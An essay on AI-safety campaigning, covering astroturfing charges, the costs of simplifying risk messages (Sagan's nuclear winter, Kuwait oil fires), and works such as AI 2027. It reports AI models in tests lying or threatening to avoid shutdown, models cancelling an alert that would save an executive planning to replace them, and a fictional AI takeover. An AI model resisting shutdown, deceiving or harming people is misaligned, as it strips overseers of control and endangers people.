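### Accusations of astroturfing

When applications opened for the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "unaccountable dark money" was paying for AI doomerism. David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Industry-backed political committees say that safety campaigners want rules that would favour Anthropic, in which some of the movement's main donors invested early. Some AI safety advocates also worry about the movement's ties to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper that many in AI safety risk being too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

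Sacks's explanation for public opinion is the weakest of these charges. Suppose ten million American adults watched a video and it permanently changed the minds of 1% of them. That would be 100,000 people, or about one adult in 2,700. Campaigners would need about 1,800 such videos, each changing different minds, to account for the two-thirds of people who want more regulation. Products, job losses and news coverage reach far more people.

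The charge of concealment is harder to dismiss, although it fits some programmes much better than others. Hank Green of SciShow has said publicly that he doubts the central fear of his sponsor, ControlAI. The bootcamp is a more difficult case because the creators in it may not mention AI until the organisers call on them. A fan who sees a favourite comedian endorse an AI campaign in 2028 may not know that MIRI helped pay for the comedian's start.

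One of the bootcamp's creators told Transformer that artists have always needed resources, and that audiences respond only if they feel a real connection. That is a good defence of the creators' sincerity, but the audience can't learn from it who paid.

The industry has spent heavily too, and much of its money goes directly into elections. Its main vehicles are super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Besides Leading the Future, there are committees backed by Meta and by technology figures allied with Trump, and Sacks has started one of his own. At the rate the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on its creator programme, it would take more than 60 years to get through the $75 million that Leading the Future has reported raising. (Safety donors are hardly poor, however, and have spent far more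 than that on persuading elites.)

Super PACs have to report their donors, so outsiders can often trace their funding more easily than a nonprofit's grant to a video maker. Industry figures have also used the methods they criticise. Andreessen's firm finished an eight-week fellowship for content creators a couple of weeks before he complained about the bootcamp.

It isn't clear how much trust an AI campaign would lose if people learned that donors had organised its support. Leicht argues that the greatest loss would be among lawmakers, who treat active supporters as a sign of wider public opinion. Suppose 200 voters write to a lawmaker about AI. If one worried voter in fifty writes without prompting, the letters represent 10,000 worried people. If a campaign has made writing so easy that one in five does it, they represent only 1,000. A lawmaker who discovers the campaign would be right to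 take the letters less seriously.

But lawmakers can also judge public opinion from polls based on random samples, which would still show that most people want AI regulated, whoever paid for the letters. The letters add evidence that some voters care enough to act, and a charge of astroturfing can discredit that evidence. That would be a serious loss for AI campaigners, who already have majority support and mainly lack salience.

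The public might react badly to hidden persuasion too, as some users did when a chatbot in a study by Velez and colleagues slipped in arguments. Viewers might feel the same about a creator whose funding they discovered later, although many are used to sponsored videos and may not mind.

A campaign that names its funder at the start loses little and leaves opponents with less to expose. Disclosure wouldn't satisfy officials who distrust anything a particular donor pays for. Safety groups could do more to reduce that distrust by finding other donors, and moderate groups could refuse money from people who also fund protests.

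## Does simplifying a message cost credibility?

A campaign that is open about its funding can still lose people's trust by exaggerating. Every short message leaves something out, so campaigners who want broad reach need to know which omissions people will later hold against them.

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to Discover magazine as a "double ethical bind". Scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also want to prevent disasters, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and mention few doubts. He knew of no formula for resolving this, and said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

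Opponents often quoted the passage without that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to Schneider a line he had never said, that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider replied that he had been criticising the media's demand for soundbites, which leaves no time for either the caveats or the full range of threats. His own remark about scary scenarios was cut short in the same way, and it does sound like advice when read alone.

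Schneider suggested that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write about the same subject at several lengths, from short articles to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also wanted them to say openly that science can estimate what might happen and how likely it is, but that what to do about it depends on people's values. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) objects that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they discuss their latest findings. That may be a good reason for some scientists to stay out of campaigning, but campaigners can't avoid the bind that way.

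### Four ways to simplify a claim

People who complain about simplification can mean several things. Suppose that in each of 100 runs, researchers tell an AI model they are about to switch it off. The model accepts this in 88 runs, lies to the researchers in 11 and threatens an employee in one. The researchers can't tell whether it detected that the situation was invented.

| What a campaign does | What it tells people | What they may wrongly believe |
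|---|---|---|
| Omits detail | "In tests, an AI model sometimes lied to avoid being switched off. It may have known it was only a test." | Very little, though they don't learn how often it lied |
| Omits uncertainty | "In tests, an AI model sometimes lied to avoid being switched off." | That it would certainly do the same in real use |
| Chooses the most alarming example | "An AI model threatened an employee during a test." | That threats were common |
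| Says something false | "AI models threaten anyone who tries to switch them off." | That this happens all the time, to real people |

Disputes about simplifying are mostly over omitting uncertainty and choosing alarming examples, because both can give the audience the wrong idea even when every word is true. Hardly anyone objects to omitting detail or defends saying something false. Lack of time is often a poor excuse for omitting uncertainty, since the sentence about it in the example takes only about three seconds to say.

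### Nuclear winter in a magazine and in a journal

In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) warned readers of Parade, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers, about a danger most of them had never heard of. He wrote that a nuclear war would set cities on fire. The smoke would rise too high for rain to wash it out, and it would block sunlight for months. Crops would fail and most of the survivors would starve.

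Sagan and four colleagues had worked this out with a computer model. Their technical paper, also called *Nuclear winter*, appeared in Science on 23 December 1983, almost eight weeks after the Parade article. More than 10 million Americans received that issue of Parade, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

| | Magazine article | Technical paper |
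|---|---|---|
| Land temperatures after a large war | "dropped to minus 25 Celsius" | "can reach" −15 °C to −25 °C |
| Smallest war that could cause a nuclear winter | The threshold "is very low" | The threshold "may be very low" |
| Human extinction | "a real possibility" | "cannot be excluded" |
| Reliability of the results | They could be too gloomy, but further harmful effects were likely | "necessarily imprecise", but the most probable effects were serious |

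Sagan's claims in the magazine were consistent with the paper, but he chose the coldest figure in the range and changed "may be" to "is". He also admitted that he and his colleagues might have missed something that would make the effects milder. Journalists then left out more of the doubt. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported the same temperature, and three months below freezing, as certain.

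Sagan (1983) also gave a fuller account in a long article for the journal Foreign Affairs, which began by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. According to The World (2016), he conceded in public that October that he and his colleagues might have miscalculated badly, but added, "I wouldn't want to bet my life on it". His magazine article, long essay and technical paper were much the same set of versions that Schneider later recommended. But the magazine article came out first, so critics could say that the publicity had come before the science. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) called him the star of a media campaign and its "prophet of doom".

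### How the estimates changed

The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the winds that would carry warmth from the oceans over the land. Better models gave milder results. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, expected something closer to a "nuclear fall", which would still be ruinous, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022).

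In 1990 *Climate and Smoke*, a paper by Turco, Toon and others in Sagan's group, put the average midsummer cooling on land at 10 to 20 °C in the northern mid-latitudes, with freezing temperatures in some places. The group wrote that the predicted effects had changed little since 1983. But this new estimate was a fall in temperature, whereas the figure in Parade was the temperature itself. If a summer day normally averages 20 °C, a fall of 15 °C leaves it at 5 °C. That is cold enough to ruin a harvest, but 30 degrees warmer than the −25 °C that millions of people had read about.

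Later research has supported the basic idea but hasn't settled how bad the effects would be. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes a 2008 study of a large war that found cooling of 7 to 8 °C lasting for years. Most studies of a war between India and Pakistan have found a smaller but still serious effect. But in 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, found that such a war would not cause a nuclear winter, because they expected less of the smoke to rise high enough to cause one.

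The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains why the climate effects of nuclear war are still so uncertain. Researchers have to estimate how many weapons explode, what burns, how much soot that makes, how high the soot rises and how the climate responds, and the errors multiply. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the final result could be wrong by a factor of 32. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) adds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt them.

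### What Sagan gained and lost

The warning quickly reached Congress, which held hearings, invited Sagan to testify and ordered the Defense Department to review the science. More than 25 researchers in four countries worked on detailed studies over the following years. Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* credits the "stark simplicity" of the "nuclear winter" image for how fast it caught on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* says the article changed the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

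It is harder to show that the idea of nuclear winter changed policy. Scouras and colleagues find that officials mostly used it to support what they already believed. President Reagan cited it in favour of his missile defence programme, which Sagan opposed. The Defense Department concluded that the danger strengthened the case for its existing policy of deterrence.

Sagan wanted the world's arsenals, then more than 50,000 warheads, cut below the number that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at between 500 and 2,000. His demand depended on this threshold, one of the least certain parts of the theory, so changing "may be" to "is" mattered more there than anywhere else in the article. Opponents of disarmament had good reason to attack the number. Ross reports that the physicist Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" without directly denying that a nuclear war could cool the climate.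 To challenge Sagan's case for the cuts, Teller only had to argue that the science was uncertain.

Sagan's fame made such attacks easier. He had contributed less to the science than his co-authors, according to Smithsonian magazine, but the public associated the theory with him, so people's feelings about him affected what they thought of it.

Even so, exaggeration probably wasn't the main reason interest faded. Scouras and colleagues put the end of the Cold War first, followed by impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science with politics and the difficulty of resolving the uncertainties. But critics can still point to the early figures. More than thirty years later, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) argued that the estimates had shrunk so far that the term "nuclear winter" was questionable.

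### The forecast about Kuwait's oil fires

Sagan's next prominent warning proved publicly wrong. On 22 January 1991, as Iraqi forces began setting fire to oil wells in Kuwait, he said on the television programme Nightline that the effects would be very similar to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused a "year without a summer". He said crop failures seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere (Discover (1992)).

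Most of the smoke rose only about two miles. It was paler than expected, and its particles mixed with water, so rain probably washed them out quickly. The Gulf became dark and cold, but the Asian monsoon still arrived, and Sagan admitted in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* that Asia had been spared.

Sagan's colleague Richard Turco partly blamed television. Sagan had spoken for about two minutes, and Turco told Discover that in such interviews "all the contingencies get dropped out", which leaves a scientist stuck with one prediction. Newspaper coverage gives this explanation some support. A week after the broadcast, the Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) described the same danger with the conditions included, explaining how Kuwait's smoke would differ from Tambora's and saying that nobody could be certain of the outcome.

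But more time wouldn't have made the forecast right, since the longer article also called famine in Asia likely enough to affect war plans. Viewers most needed to hear how much scientists disagreed, which Sagan could have told them in one sentence. Expectations ranged from slight local cooling to global catastrophe, according to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, and some meteorologists compared the fires to spraying a hose into Niagara Falls.

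Critics used the mistake against nuclear winter as well. Fred Singer, who had argued with Sagan on Nightline, cited the fires in an article for the Independent Institute that called the whole theory "politics disguised as science". American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) claims that the fires proved the theory false. They couldn't have, because they produced less than 1% of the smoke expected from a full nuclear war. But they did show that Turco and his colleagues were wrong about how such smoke behaves, which was a fair reason to doubt some of their other figures.

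### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave people facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some people saw only a number, while others also saw a range or a phrase saying that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Campaigners should therefore probably give a range when they can.

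The uncertainty in those experiments was small and ordinary, while doubts about AI are much larger and include open disagreement between experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that telling people about a margin of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but telling them that experts disagreed was more likely to reduce trust or belief. AI campaigners therefore can't assume that admitting disagreement is harmless.

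Hiding uncertainty may do more damage to credibility later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) told people about a new COVID-19 vaccine in either confident or uncertain terms, then told them it had turned out less effective than hoped. Trust fell further among those who had heard the confident version. Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 forecasts could increase support for using them at first, but that later changes to the forecasts could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science. A campaign that expects a result within a month might accept that risk, but one that will still be making forecasts in five years has much more to lose.

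### Fear and advocacy

Frightening messages often work, at least on health. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups totalling more than 27,000 people. Messages designed to frighten had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when the recommended action had to be done only once. The paper found no conditions in which fear backfired. If the same pattern holds for AI risk, fear would work better for getting people to sign a petition than for getting them to follow AI policy for years.

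But the studies measured whether people accepted the message, not whether they trusted its sender a year later. Most were also about dangers that people can reduce themselves, such as smoking. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information the most, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. A campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them could therefore choose one that makes people do less.

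Scientists also worry that recommending a policy will make them look biased. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. One reported a finding, and others called for action or for particular policies. People found him about equally credible when he reported the finding, called for action in general or wanted limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power. None of the statements affected trust in climate scientists as a whole.

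Which policy a scientist supports therefore seems to matter more than whether they support one at all. Most Americans favour safety standards for AI, so a scientist who calls for them probably risks little, but one who calls for a worldwide halt may risk more. Taking sides between political parties is riskier. Zhang (2023) told some Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump's supporters then trusted Nature much less and asked for fewer of its articles about COVID-19, while Biden's supporters hardly changed.

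### A book with a six-word argument

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, so it can behave well in training while pursuing something its makers never intended. The argument compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would have little reason to keep us alive, and that we couldn't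 stop it. They add that engineers couldn't learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

The title omits detail, but the authors have very few doubts for it to hide. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it. The Guardian's review was favourable, but the reviewers for The New York Times and New Scientist were unconvinced. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who take AI risk seriously. Clara Collier wrote in the magazine Asterisk that the book's argument depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that it didn't properly defend. MacAskill, the co-founder of effective altruism, made a similar objection and thought the comparison with evolution weak. These critics had read the whole book and objected to its argument, so a longer title wouldn't have satisfied them.

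Some campaigners complain that specialists wasted the book's publicity with such caveats. They think everyone in the field should have joined in the alarm and added qualifications only after a halt to AI development had become a normal subject for politicians. The video essayist CJ the X similarly advised the organisers of the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp to lose control of the narrative. CJ told Transformer, "I'm not convinced that they're willing to let go of being right."

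The main reply is that many of the specialists disagreed with the book. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't honestly say that everyone will die. That would be a falsehood, as in the last row of the table of simplifications, and it would be easy to expose because these specialists publish their estimates and argue about them on open forums. It is also unclear whether their caveats did much harm. Far more people probably saw the national newspapers' reviews than the specialists' objections, and those reviewers would have had doubts anyway.

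However, specialists could have chosen what to say first. Someone who believes in a 10% risk can open with "I think the authors are too confident" or with "Nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that is roughly where I think we are." Both are honest, but listeners can tell from the second that the speaker is worried too, and it uses the kind of metaphor Schneider wanted. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, is even briefer. According to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a crowd of video creators in Berkeley that when he meets strangers in bars and airports he says, "I think we might all die." That is six words, the same length as the book's title, and it is clearly an opinion he isn't certain of.

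### A forecast with a date in its name

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

The forecasters were less sure of the date than their title suggests. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median, the year by which he gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, was 2028. Some of his colleagues expected it later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12%, 2030 10% and all later years together 43%, with no later year above 9%. The most likely year is then 2027, even though there is an 80%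 chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median is 2030.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast to around 2030, and in December the group published a new model with later dates than its first. Newspapers reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In April the forecasters moved their dates earlier because AI had improved faster than they had assumed.

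The group openly revised its estimates and explained why, as forecasters should when they get new evidence, but the title can't be revised. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, opponents will be able to quote it against every later warning, including warnings from people who never accepted the date. The COVID-19 experiments suggest that some of the public will also hold the change in estimates against the forecasters. A title without a year might have attracted fewer readers, but it would not have gone out of date.

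### Two popular videos

Drew Spartz's video about an AI blackmail experiment succeeded after he changed the title to mention "murder" instead of blackmail. Anthropic's research also included a simulated murder. In one test, AI models read invented company emails in which an executive who planned to replace them was trapped in a room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. Most of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. No real person was in danger, and Anthropic called the situation extremely contrived.

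Spartz therefore chose the most alarming example. Whether he misled people depends on whether they learned that the victim was imaginary. Those who watched the video could find that out. But if one in twenty people who saw the title clicked on it, 10 million views would mean that another 190 million people saw only the title. Adding the three words "in a test" would have made the title much fairer.

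Avisha NessAiver's TikTok on data-centre water use suggests that an accurate message can still reach a large audience. The bootcamp let creators post almost anything that wasn't cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and he chose to correct a popular exaggeration. Transformer reports that the video got 6 million views and more than 800,000 likes. Andy Masley's long and influential essay on the same subject got 452 likes. But the video is only one success among hundreds of posts, and people may enjoy hearing that a common belief is wrong more than a careful account of a risk.

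Correcting an exaggeration that helps your own side may also make people trust you more. In a 1966 experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. An AI campaigner who tells opponents of data centres that a claim about water is wrong loses a useful argument, but they may take the campaigner's next warning more seriously.

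NessAiver later posted a second video with more nuance, the sort of layering Schneider recommended. But a follow-up seldom reaches as many people as a viral hit, so creators should put the most important qualification in the first video.
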